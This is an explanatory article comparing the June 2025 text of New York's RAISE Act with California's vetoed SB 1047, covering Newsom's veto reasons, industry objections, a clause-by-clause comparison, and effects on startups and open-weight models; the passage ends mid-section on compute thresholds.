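# Did New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, repeat the flaws of California's SB 1047?

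## What was SB 1047, why was it vetoed, and who said the RAISE Act repeated it?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York law on the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Critics said it revived SB 1047, a California bill on the same subject that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September 2024, and repeated its flaws. The sponsors said they had written the act to avoid those flaws.

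The dispute was about the text that both houses passed in June 2025, which differs from the final law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law closely tracks SB 53, a California statute that came after SB 1047.

### Some vocabulary

Both bills determined which AI models they covered largely by how much computing went into training them. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) until the model does well on its training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Both bills set a threshold of 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. For comparison, Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* gives an estimate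 of 10^25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

Compute cost is the price of those operations at market rates for cloud computing, and both bills set the threshold at $100 million. As chips get cheaper, 10^26 operations cost less, so a cost threshold will exclude models that a compute threshold alone would cover.

Developers can make a capable model without an enormous new training run. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on additional data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Knowledge distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar abilities. Developers use distillation to make cheaper versions of their flagship models, and OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using it on ChatGPT, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025).

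An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so anyone can download, run and change it. After release, the developer can't take the model back or stop someone from fine-tuning away its safeguards, which is cheap and easy for some models. Much of the fight over SB 1047 was about this lack of control.

### The California bill

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, SB 1047, in February 2024. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, describe it as the first American bill, state or national, to deal specifically with extreme risks from frontier models. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and publish a safety plan, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", chiefly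 mass death or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Senate passed it 32–1 in May. Wiener amended it in August after hearing from industry, and it then passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate again 30–9. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Elon Musk and many Hollywood actors supported it. AI researchers split, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in favor and Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li against. Encode, one of the groups that sponsored the bill, later campaigned for the RAISE Act.

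### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) treated the choice of how to decide whom to regulate as key to the whole debate. A state can decide by the cost and amount of computation used to develop a model, or by a system's actual risks, whatever its size. He thought SB 1047 was wrong to take the first approach, and he made three objections.

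1. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so, and a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security".
2. The bill took no account of where and how anyone used a system: whether the setting was a high-risk one, whether critical decisions hung on the output, whether sensitive data was involved. It therefore put strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model.
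3. The bill lacked an empirical basis. Newsom called it a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, and he pointed to the guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was then developing, and to risk analyses under way in his own administration, as the kind of evidence he had in mind.

The first objection is that the law regulates too little, and the second is that it regulates too much. They are consistent if you think, as Newsom apparently did, that regulation should depend on how a system is used rather than on its size.

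Newsom did not object to regulating frontier AI. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted", and said a California-only law might be warranted if Congress did nothing. He mentioned briefly that the bill might curtail innovation. He did not complain about vague wording, legal liability, open-weight models or the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, though people on both coasts later attributed some of those complaints to him.

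### What the industry said

Companies and investors had been fighting SB 1047 for months, mostly on grounds that don't appear in the veto message.

Critics said the bill would hurt startups. In June 2024, the accelerator Y Combinator and a number of AI startups signed an open letter warning that the bill could hamper open-source AI and "undermine competition", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). The venture capitalists' trade association, NVCA (2024), predicted that even a slight migration of AI startups out of California would reduce the state's tax revenue. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argues that the bill favored big companies, because a startup that trained its own model would have to report safety incidents in every derivative of that model, while firms that built on someone else's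 model had lighter duties. That problem could only affect a startup with more than $100 million to spend on training.

Critics also said SB 1047 would discourage companies from releasing open models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* explains their reasoning. A company has little or no control over a model once other people have downloaded it, but the bill would make the company partly responsible for what they do with it. The safe choice for a company like Meta would then be to stop releasing its models, which would hurt the small firms that build on them. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, called the proposal "troubling" for similar reasons. The AI Alliance, an industry group that favors open development, expected startups to become more dependent on proprietary systems.

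Another objection concerned liability for what other people do with a developer's model. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, wrote for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill made developers answerable for the "downstream use or modification of their models". NVCA went further, saying the bill aimed to prevent "any kind of foreseeable harm". This overstates the bill's scope a good deal, since it covered only harms on the scale of mass casualties or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote more carefully that the bill would have created new statutory liability for developers whose models caused or "materially enabled" a critical harm, which could have meant significant legal risk.

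NVCA called the bill's standards "exceedingly ambiguous". Developers of open models disliked the shutdown requirement, often called a "kill switch", because they can't shut down copies on other people's computers. The bill also required cloud providers to monitor customers who were training large models, which raised worries about surveillance and about competitors seeing each other's business.

Some of this criticism was out of date by the time the bill reached Newsom. Y Combinator's letter and Midha's article both date from June 2024. In August, Wiener dropped a penalty for perjury and a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. He also narrowed the shutdown requirement during the debate.

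Newsom and the industry alleged mostly different flaws. Newsom objected that the bill used a size-based threshold, ignored how a system is used, and lacked supporting evidence. The industry objected to the burden on startups, the threat to open models, liability for other people's misuse, vague duties, the kill switch, and the monitoring of cloud customers. Their objections came closest on the compute threshold, which critics outside government also called too rigid. But startups feared that the bill would reach too many developers, while Newsom feared that it would reach too few. Exempting more small companies to reassure Y Combinator would have strengthened Newsom's objection to the size-based threshold.

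### How the bill came to New York

After the veto, Tech:NYC, an association of New York technology companies, published *What New York Can Learn from California’s AI Safety Bill Failure*. It noted that legislators in Albany were "poised to consider similar legislation" in their next session and told them what to avoid. Tech:NYC objected to vague language in SB 1047, such as the ban on releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It also said the bill had discouraged large developers from making their models public, and called the kill switch extremely burdensome. Taking up Newsom's point about size, it argued that the rules should vary with the use. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about returning a sweater should not face the same regulation as a product that suggests treatments for a serious disease.

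Tech:NYC gave all of this as the reason SB 1047 failed. Of its four complaints about the text, only the one about size appears in the veto message. Tech:NYC also blamed the process, noting that Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, had publicly opposed the bill.

By January 2025 Bores had an unpublished draft that he hoped would revive some of the ideas in SB 1047, according to an MIT Technology Review article reprinted by Government Technology. He had gone through the objections to the California bill and made "a lot of changes" as a result, saying that "parts of the criticism were in good faith and could make improvements." Wiener was pleased that his bill had inspired another and advised New York's legislators to "buckle up and get ready."

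Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill* quotes him calling it "simplified and streamlined" but "focused on the same problem". He had consulted the major AI labs while drafting it, and he hoped to win over many of the people who had opposed Wiener's SB 1047. Wiener, meanwhile, had announced a much narrower California bill at the end of February, a few days before Bores introduced his. It covered whistleblowers and support for AI development, and it grew into SB 53, a law focused mainly on transparency that Newsom signed in September 2025.

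The March draft changed considerably in the legislature, losing its outside audits and whistleblower protections, among other things. The June text passed on 12 June 2025, by 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes likened the bill to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars.

### Who made the comparison

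Logan Kolas made this criticism most directly in *NY's AI laws won’t work. We need a national framework*, an opinion article published after Newsom had signed SB 53. He wrote that the RAISE Act "codifies the approach to AI regulation that California explicitly rejected", and that it "much more closely resembles" SB 1047 than SB 53. The comparison has some support. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also found the original RAISE Act stricter than SB 53 in several ways, including a bar on deploying models that posed unreasonable risks, the same provision that Tech:NYC had singled out in SB 1047. But Kolas also wrote that Newsom had rejected SB 1047 because of its "vague mandates", a reason Newsom did not give.

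Marc Alessi, a former assemblyman who runs the Business Incubator Association of New York State, called SB 1047 "the bill on which New York's RAISE Act is based" in *New York needs balance in AI*, which first ran in the Times Union of Albany. He urged Hochul to follow Newsom and veto the RAISE Act. He too described the veto message loosely. He wrote that Newsom had warned that such a broad proposal would freeze innovation, but Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered too few models.

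Observers with no stake in the fight also traced the RAISE Act to SB 1047. Miller (2025), in *New York lawmakers send frontier AI safety bill to governor for approval*, described it as "modeled after" the California proposal, and Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) described it as "inspired by" that proposal. Bores would probably have agreed, since he had set out to revive SB 1047. But this origin does little to settle whether the RAISE Act repeated SB 1047's flaws, because a bill can be based on another and leave out the parts that people objected to. An article in the National Law Review describes the RAISE Act in roughly those terms, as a more focused bill shaped partly by SB 1047's failure.

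Some criticism of the RAISE Act applied only to an earlier version of the bill. City Journal's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) appeared the day before the final votes and compared the act to SB 1047 because both targeted expensive frontier models. The June text did target such models, but the article also criticized mandatory audits, which lawmakers had already removed.

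*Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, a June 2025 issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, called the bill "the new SB 1047." It was referring to the lobbying and predicting another big fight, not accusing the bill of repeating SB 1047's flaws. The Chamber of Progress, which had fought SB 1047, was now asking Hochul for a veto. Bores said that Andreessen Horowitz, Midha's firm, was calling members of New York's congressional delegation to get them to speak out against the bill. The newsletter took the bill's side on at least one point, disputing the Chamber's charge that legislators had rushed it.

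Other opponents repeated complaints made against SB 1047 without mentioning that bill. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) wrote to Hochul for the trade association NetChoice five days after the RAISE Act passed. He argued that the act put liability on developers "instead of malicious actors" and that its standards, including "unreasonable risk", were "perilously ambiguous". Both objections need an answer, whether or not anyone compares the two bills.

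Before he introduced the bill, Bores told Pluribus News that he had taken out the most controversial parts of Wiener's proposal.

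## Which parts of SB 1047 did the RAISE Act keep, change or drop?

Comparing the bill texts is a direct way to check Bores's claim that he had taken out the most controversial parts. The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), is five pages long. SB 1047 is about three times as long in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy from an online archive of AI laws. Much of the extra length is rules for cloud companies, auditors, whistleblowers and new public bodies, none of which are in the June text. The March draft falls between the two.

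| | SB 1047 as passed | March draft | June text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or fine-tuned from such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | Developers that have trained a model above the same two lines, or distilled one from it, and spent over $100 million in total | As in March, but a distilled model counts only if it cost over $5 million |
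| Start of duties | Before training | Before deployment; first-time developers need a partial plan before training | Before deployment |
| Critical harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage, by four routes | 100 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, by two routes | As in March, with narrower wording |
| Safety plan | Detailed; published with redactions | Similar, somewhat shorter | Shorter again |
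| Deployment ban | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Annual, from 2026 | Annual | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel | Yes | None |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | None | None |
| New public bodies | Board of Frontier Models; consortium to plan a public computing cluster | None | None |
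| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat; also damages | Up to 5% of total compute cost, then 15%; $10,000 per employee for retaliation | Up to $10 million, then $30 million |

### What New York kept

The main duties in SB 1047 all have counterparts in the June text of the RAISE Act, and parts of the clauses match almost word for word. Both bills set thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $100 million in computing costs, and both let the developer reasonably estimate that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. Both require a written safety and security protocol, a published copy with redactions, and a yearly review that takes account of new capabilities and industry practice. Developers must also keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the testing procedure, for as long as the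 model is in use plus five years.

The RAISE Act also kept the deployment ban. The June text bars a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Tech:NYC had warned the state government about this provision, which was the same in every version of the New York bill.

The incident categories are nearly identical too. Both bills list four kinds of event:

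- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- theft, escape or unauthorized access involving the model's weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of the model.

Both bills require developers to report an event only if it demonstrates an increased risk of critical harm, so a developer wouldn't have to report all unusual chatbot behavior. SB 1047 covered unauthorized use only if it caused or enabled a critical harm. The June text of the RAISE Act drops that limit and also covers any critical harm that the developer knows has occurred.

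The RAISE Act dropped SB 1047's provisions for updating the thresholds the two bills shared. SB 1047 required a state agency to update the compute thresholds every year from 2027, and it indexed the dollar amounts to inflation. The RAISE Act fixed both, so only a new law could change them. Newsom had wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, and on this point the RAISE Act was less flexible than the bill he vetoed.

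### The safety plan and the incident report

Under the June text, a large developer's plan has to do five things.

1. Describe reasonable protections and procedures that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm if the company carried them out successfully.
2. Describe cybersecurity measures that would do the same for the risk of someone stealing or misusing the model, including sophisticated attackers.
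3. Describe in detail how the company tests for unreasonable risk. The tests have to consider whether people could misuse the model, modify it, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to build another frontier model. They also have to consider whether the model could evade the control of its developer or user.
4. Enable the developer or a third party to comply with the act.
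5. Name senior staff who are responsible for compliance.

Before deploying the model, the company must implement the plan and publish it. It can redact material to protect public safety, trade secrets, legally confidential information, or the privacy of employees and customers. It must send the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Either office can request a fuller version, with only the redactions that federal law requires. Neither office has to approve the plan before deployment.

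Under SB 1047, the attorney general could ask for the unredacted plan, and the company's outside auditor could see any unredacted material the audit required. The bill exempted the attorney general's copy from California's public records law, but the June text of the RAISE Act has no matching exemption.

SB 1047 also required a more detailed plan, with requirements stated objectively and specifically enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. The plan had to explain when the developer would shut a model down and how it could amend the plan. The developer also had to assess separately whether the model could cause a critical harm, and a senior executive had to sign a compliance statement every year. The RAISE Act's June text has no separate duty to assess the model. Developers must test because they have to carry out their own plans.

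The March draft had kept a version of the rule about specificity, but the final amendments replaced it with item 4, which is much vaguer. The change made the plan easier to write and harder for anyone outside the company to check. In her signing memorandum, Hochul later objected to the bill's wording more generally, writing that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Senate Bill 8828, which overhauls the act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

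Incident reports are much simpler. The 72 hours run from when the developer learns of the incident, or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The report goes to the attorney general and the homeland security division, and it contains:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

A company that discovered that its model had been stolen could meet the RAISE Act's reporting requirement in a few sentences. SB 1047 set the same deadline for reports but didn't specify what they should contain.

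### What counts as a critical harm

SB 1047's threshold for harm was "mass casualties" or $500 million in damage. The RAISE Act changed this to 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The New York threshold is higher for property damage. For deaths and injuries, the comparison is unclear because SB 1047 didn't define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide what it meant.

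The more important change is in how the harm has to come about. SB 1047 recognized four routes:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- any other grave harm to public safety of comparable severity.

New York kept the weapons and autonomous crime routes and dropped the other two. It also tightened the autonomous crime route, which covered a model acting with "limited" human intervention in the March draft but requires "no meaningful human intervention" in the June text.

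SB 1047 explicitly covered cases like a hacker using a model's precise instructions to knock out a power grid. The RAISE Act's June text probably doesn't, because the attack involves no weapon in the listed categories and a person directed it. A lawyer could argue that the model aided and abetted a crime, which the definition mentions, but the hacker's request for instructions looks like meaningful human intervention, which would defeat that argument. The June text could still apply if an AI agent broke into the grid by itself.

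New York's definition is broader in at least one respect, though. SB 1047 excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a public chemistry textbook. The June text has no such exclusion, so a developer whose model repeated that information would have to rely on the general rule about harms that other people inflict, which lawmakers tightened in June.

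New York's definition also counts property damage from weapons, whereas SB 1047's weapons provision required mass casualties. If a radiological device contaminated a business district without hurting anyone, $1 billion in damage would be enough to meet New York's definition. Under SB 1047, the incident could have qualified only through the catch-all provision.

### When the duties begin

SB 1047's duties began before training, when a developer already had to have cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down, and a finished safety plan. The developer therefore had to plan for a model whose abilities it could only guess at, but these requirements also protected the model while it was being built.

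The June text moves these duties to the point before deployment. A company training its first frontier model could finish it and keep it on its servers without a plan, even though a thief could already steal it. The duty to report incidents is a partial exception because it doesn't depend on deployment. Once a company counts as a large developer, it has to report the theft of an unreleased model.

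The March draft partly filled this gap. It required a company to publish a plan before training its first model above the thresholds, though the plan could leave out the testing procedures. Lawmakers removed this requirement in June.

The RAISE Act's definition of "deploy" covers a developer's own use of a model as well as making it available to others. There are exceptions for training or developing that model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law. If a company's engineers start using an unreleased model to write software for other products, the company has deployed it and must already have the plan and safeguards in place. Using one model to help develop its successor also seems to count, since the development exception covers only work on the model being used.

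SB 1047 covered internal use too, since its duties applied to any use that was not exclusively for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. But it also imposed other duties before a model was used, whereas nearly all of the RAISE Act's duties depend on whether the company has begun to use the model.

### What lawmakers dropped, and when

New York reprints a bill with a new letter each time lawmakers amend it. Open States' *A 6453* (2025) dates the Assembly's A print to 16 May, and its *S 6953* (2025) dates the Senate's to 3 June. Both pages date the B print to 9 June, and both houses passed that version on 12 June.

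The original version, the New York State Senate's print of 27 March, was considerably closer to SB 1047. It required a yearly outside audit and a published version of the auditor's report. It protected employees who told the company or the attorney general about a serious risk. Like SB 1047, it tied fines to a company's spending on computing, but it halved the percentages and applied them to total spending across all the company's frontier models. It also copied two of SB 1047's more aggressive liability provisions. One voided contracts that shifted liability to customers, and the other let courts disregard corporate structures that companies had set up to avoid paying.

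The New York State Senate's A print replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. It also limited the bill to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York and made the homeland security division the main recipient of plans and reports. It kept the audits and the whistleblower protections.

The B print removed both, along with the two liability provisions and the planning requirement for first-time developers. It restored the attorney general as a recipient alongside the homeland security division. It also added the $5 million minimum for distilled models, counted only the final training run toward compute cost, and ruled out private lawsuits under the act. Nearly all of these changes favored developers. The act gives employees no new whistleblower rights, but it leaves other laws in force, so they would keep any rights they already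 had.

### Criticism of a bill that had changed

Much of the lobbying took place before the B print. On 12 May, eight trade associations and policy groups and one individual wrote to the legislature's leaders. Their letter, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), objected to the annual audits, citing the subsection that required them, and said the audits would hurt small developers most. It also argued that tying fines to computing costs and headcount "penalizes the very resources that drive AI research and development."

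The March draft contained audit provisions and compute-based fines, as the letter said, but the bill that passed had neither. The Assembly issued its A print four days after the letter, and the Senate's version of that print had fixed fines instead. The audit provisions stayed in the bill for another four weeks.

Some of the letter was inaccurate even about the March draft. Fines didn't depend on a company's headcount. The $10,000 penalty was for each employee the company had retaliated against, and the money went to that employee. The signatories also warned that the bill might require "affirmative approval" before a company released or significantly updated a model, but nothing in the draft gave anyone the power to approve models. The letter implied that audits had to happen before release, but they were annual, and a company that newly qualified as a large developer had 90 days before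 the requirement applied.

The complaint about geography was fairer. The March draft had no territorial limit, and the signatories feared that New York would regulate developers across the country. The limit added later only partly addresses this, because the bill still covers a California company whose model operates in New York.

Like City Journal, eWeek missed the removal of the third-party audit requirement. Its article *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed the audits among the duties in the bill that had just passed, which made the RAISE Act look closer to SB 1047 than it was.

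### The sponsors' list of differences

Supporters could correctly say that the June text of the RAISE Act required no kill switch or audits and created no new agency. These omissions came about in different ways.

No version of the RAISE Act included SB 1047's kill switch requirement, which Bores had already left out of the draft that Government Technology described in January 2025. The requirement was narrower than its critics suggested, since it covered only training and the copies of a model that the developer controlled, not copies that other people had downloaded. Leaving it out still dropped a real duty, because SB 1047 would have made developers build and maintain a way to stop their own systems quickly. Under the RAISE Act, the attorney general could seek an injunction, an ordinary legal remedy, against a company that violated the act, and this might force the company to withdraw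 a model.

Unlike SB 1047, the June text has no audit requirement, but this was a late concession, not part of the original design. Bores's January draft included audits, and he emphasized the importance of both third-party audits and whistleblower protections in *The RAISE Act*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about the proposed bill. The last amendments removed both.

The claim about a new agency is also correct. SB 1047 would have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations and guidance. The RAISE Act gave New York's existing homeland security division copies of plans and incident reports, but no power to write rules. The January draft also left out CalCompute, California's proposed public computing cluster. Leaving it out did not reduce developers' obligations, since the cluster was meant to widen access to computing.

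Another difference reported in January is mostly one of wording. Government Technology noted that Bores had dropped SB 1047's term "advanced persistent threat", which refers to well-resourced attackers such as those trying to steal a model. The June text also omits the term, but it still requires a company's cybersecurity plan to deal with "sophisticated actors", a phrase SB 1047 used in the same clause.

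## Would the bill have burdened startups and open models, and did it measure risk by the wrong thing?

Critics of the RAISE Act complained most about its effect on startups. In June 2025 the Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the bill, claiming it would "be an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, as Transformer reported. The Chamber put their number at 9,000. A month earlier it had signed a joint letter, published by R Street Institute, that put the number at more than 2,000. Neither figure measures how many of those companies the bill would have regulated.

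About thirty venture investors, including Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures and Ron Conway of SV Angel, had written to the legislature's leaders on 29 May. Their letter, in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), was mainly about the annual audits. They argued that there were few qualified AI auditors, so mandatory audits would delay new models and give an unproven industry power over everyone's release schedule, and that big companies would cope with this better than startups. The argument was reasonable, but lawmakers removed the audits eleven days later, so most of the letter's case against the bill no longer applied.

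The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned for longer. In a memo to legislators, it opposed the RAISE Act and two other AI bills together, warning that educators, domestic violence services and even students could face legal trouble, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. The RAISE Act put no duties on people who merely use AI, whatever the other two bills might have done. The sponsors' replies in that article did little to address this point. Bores attacked one of Andreessen Horowitz's hires, and Gounardes brought up seatbelts again.

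Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that in 2025 the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads against the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times.

### Which companies the bill covered

The American Innovators Network argued on its campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, that the $100 million threshold wouldn't protect small companies. It said the threshold counts costs over a company's whole life and includes all the research behind a model, so "every startup will eventually be covered."

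The June text sets no time limit on the spending total, as the network said. But it counts only the cost of the final training run of each frontier model, which leaves out salaries, experiments and failed attempts. A startup that spent a billion dollars over twenty years training only non-frontier models would not become a large developer.

Some worked cases show where the lines fall. Assume that each company has done no other relevant training.

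| Company | Regulated under the June text? | Regulated under SB 1047? |
|---|---|---|
| A startup fine-tunes an open-weight model for $2 million | No | No |
| A startup fine-tunes a frontier model with 3 × 10^25 operations, for $30 million | No | Yes |
| A firm distills a frontier model once, for $6 million | No, though the model counts as a frontier model | No |
| The same firm does this 17 times, for $102 million in all | Yes | No |
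| A lab trains one model above 10^26 operations, for $120 million | Yes | Yes |
| A lab trains two models, for $90 million each | No | No |

In the last case, the lab has spent $180 million on two models, but neither cost enough to be a frontier model, so none of the money counts toward the company's total. This looks more like a loophole for rich labs than a burden on startups.

For small companies, the two bills differ most on fine-tuning. Under SB 1047, enough fine-tuning created a new covered model, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains, and the company that did it took on a developer's duties. The June text of RAISE has no such rule. A lawyer might argue that a fine-tuned copy is still a frontier model because of the computing used to train the original, but a startup would have a developer's duties only if it had also spent over $100 million of its own.

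Distillation is the only way the RAISE Act could reach a company that SB 1047 would have missed, and the company would have to do a lot of it. The firm in the table has spent $96 million after 16 runs at $6 million each and still has no duties. Bores gave a similar example on The Cognitive Revolution while explaining the March draft, saying a company could qualify with one enormous model or with 20 distillations at $5 million each.

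A company could also become a large developer by buying the full intellectual property rights to a frontier model, even if it trained nothing itself, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 57* points out. A startup with little money is unlikely to do that.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the narrower complaint that the bill "represents a real risk to smaller companies" because the state might impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor, technical violations. Bores replied that the bill applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on the final training runs of frontier models, and that courts usually save maximum fines for severe violations. Gounardes gave the same $100 million figure in his New York State Senate statement on the day the bill passed.

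Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* later exaggerated Clark's remark, presenting it as a concern that enforcement might reach smaller developers. Yet the same article says the law "targets only the largest AI developers", which is closer to the law's text.

Clark has a point if "smaller" means smaller than Google. Transformer noted that a test based on spending covers labs with no revenue, probably including Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. Such a lab might have few employees and no product, yet it would face the same duties and maximum fines as Google. But it would also have spent more than $100 million on computing, so the cost of writing a safety plan probably wouldn't threaten its survival. According to Lawfare, Clark's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later cited the RAISE Act and SB 53 as laws that spare smaller companies, though he may have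 meant the amended act.

After the vote, Tech:NYC (2025) still warned that the RAISE Act and other bills would put heavy burdens on "startups and smaller companies." For the RAISE Act, this was wrong about nearly all of New York's startups, whether there were 2,000 or 9,000. Bores told Tech Brew that some New York startups and venture capital firms supported the bill (*New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, 2025).

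### Open-weight models

The better argument was that the act could hurt even startups that had no duties under it. The AI Alliance (2025) made it in a letter on 10 June, two days before the final votes.

Critics of SB 1047 had similarly argued that a cautious developer would stop publishing models it couldn't control after release. In New York, the pressure to stop would come from the duty to plan for people misusing or modifying a model. Some developers might also forbid New York companies to use their models, and startups would then have to pay for proprietary models or use outdated ones. The Alliance thought the bill would "likely serve as a de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York.

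This is a prediction about how large developers would behave, and it could come true even if no startup had to file anything. Opponents often confused it with a claim that the bill would regulate small developers directly. The Alliance's letter refers in passing to obligations on startups that build AI derived from frontier models, and the investors had warned of "prohibitive legal and financial risks" for individual developers and small teams that release open models. The June text puts no duties on either group unless they pass the $100 million threshold. The CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications companies, expected the bill to be especially harmful to publicly shared models, partly because it would remove legal protections that developers rely on. The concern about legal protections seems to refer to the March draft's rule against contracts that shift liability, which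 lawmakers had already removed.

The Alliance was right that the bill makes things harder for open developers. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, and the required tests have to account for modified versions. The original developer also stays responsible, because an ordinary open license doesn't transfer full ownership.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, liked the bill but told Bores in an interview that applying the same rule to open and closed models still makes open releases harder, because a company can monitor a model only on its own servers. He could imagine Meta training a model in 2026 and finding that the law didn't allow the company to release it.

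Bores called the bill "agnostic" about open source. He argued that almost everyone thinks some capabilities should stay unpublished, such as detailed help with a powerful bioweapon, and that under the bill companies would only have to set that limit and stick to it. As far as he could tell, no existing product reached the bill's threshold for critical harm, so the bill wouldn't restrict anything companies were already doing. He added that no board would want its product to kill 100 people, and that the legislature could change the law if it started to shut down open development.

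He also pointed out that the bill doesn't require companies to consider cyberattacks, since "maybe that ship has sailed." Hacking skill is one of the harder things to keep out of a model that is good at programming, so dropping SB 1047's cyberattack provision made the bill easier on open models. Leaving out the kill switch also helped, but the bill kept the deployment ban, which worried open developers most.

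There is little evidence that companies would have withheld their models. The Alliance's letter doesn't name a company that planned to. The open models that startups were using at the time were well below the threshold. On a mid-2025 list of large models by the research group Epoch AI, the biggest released open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold. Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth, which Labenz expected to reach 10^26, but Epoch's preliminary estimate was only about half that. So the bill would not have affected the open models startups already used, and any harm to startups would have come later, with bigger models.

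Banning New York users in its license might not have helped a developer much either. The June text covers frontier models that operate even partly in the state. Copies of a published model would soon be running there whatever the license said, so a developer couldn't be confident that the ban would exempt it from the law.

The sponsors' evidence doesn't settle whether the act would have discouraged open releases. Gounardes (2025), writing with Bores in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, pointed out in August that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI. This is good evidence that some developers can comply with such rules, but it doesn't show that they would also publish their models' weights. Bores, in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, compared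 the act to New York's cybersecurity rules of 2017 and 2019, which did not drive Wall Street out of the state. But banks earn a lot of money in New York, while a company that gives its model away has less to lose by withholding it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and lawmakers rewrote RAISE's June text, so nobody saw how open developers would behave under either bill. The Alliance's worry seems plausible for future models that are dangerous enough to be hard to release safely. But "de facto ban" is too strong, because the bill would have let companies publish models of any size that posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, has noted that the two bills drew similar objections, including that compliance would burden smaller open-source developers more than big closed labs.

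### Training compute as a measure of risk

The Alliance also objected to the bill's use of training compute to measure risk. It called the number of operations "a bad proxy for actual risk" because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. It said that smaller, efficient models were already competing with the largest ones and that the bill was obsolete before anyone had voted on it.

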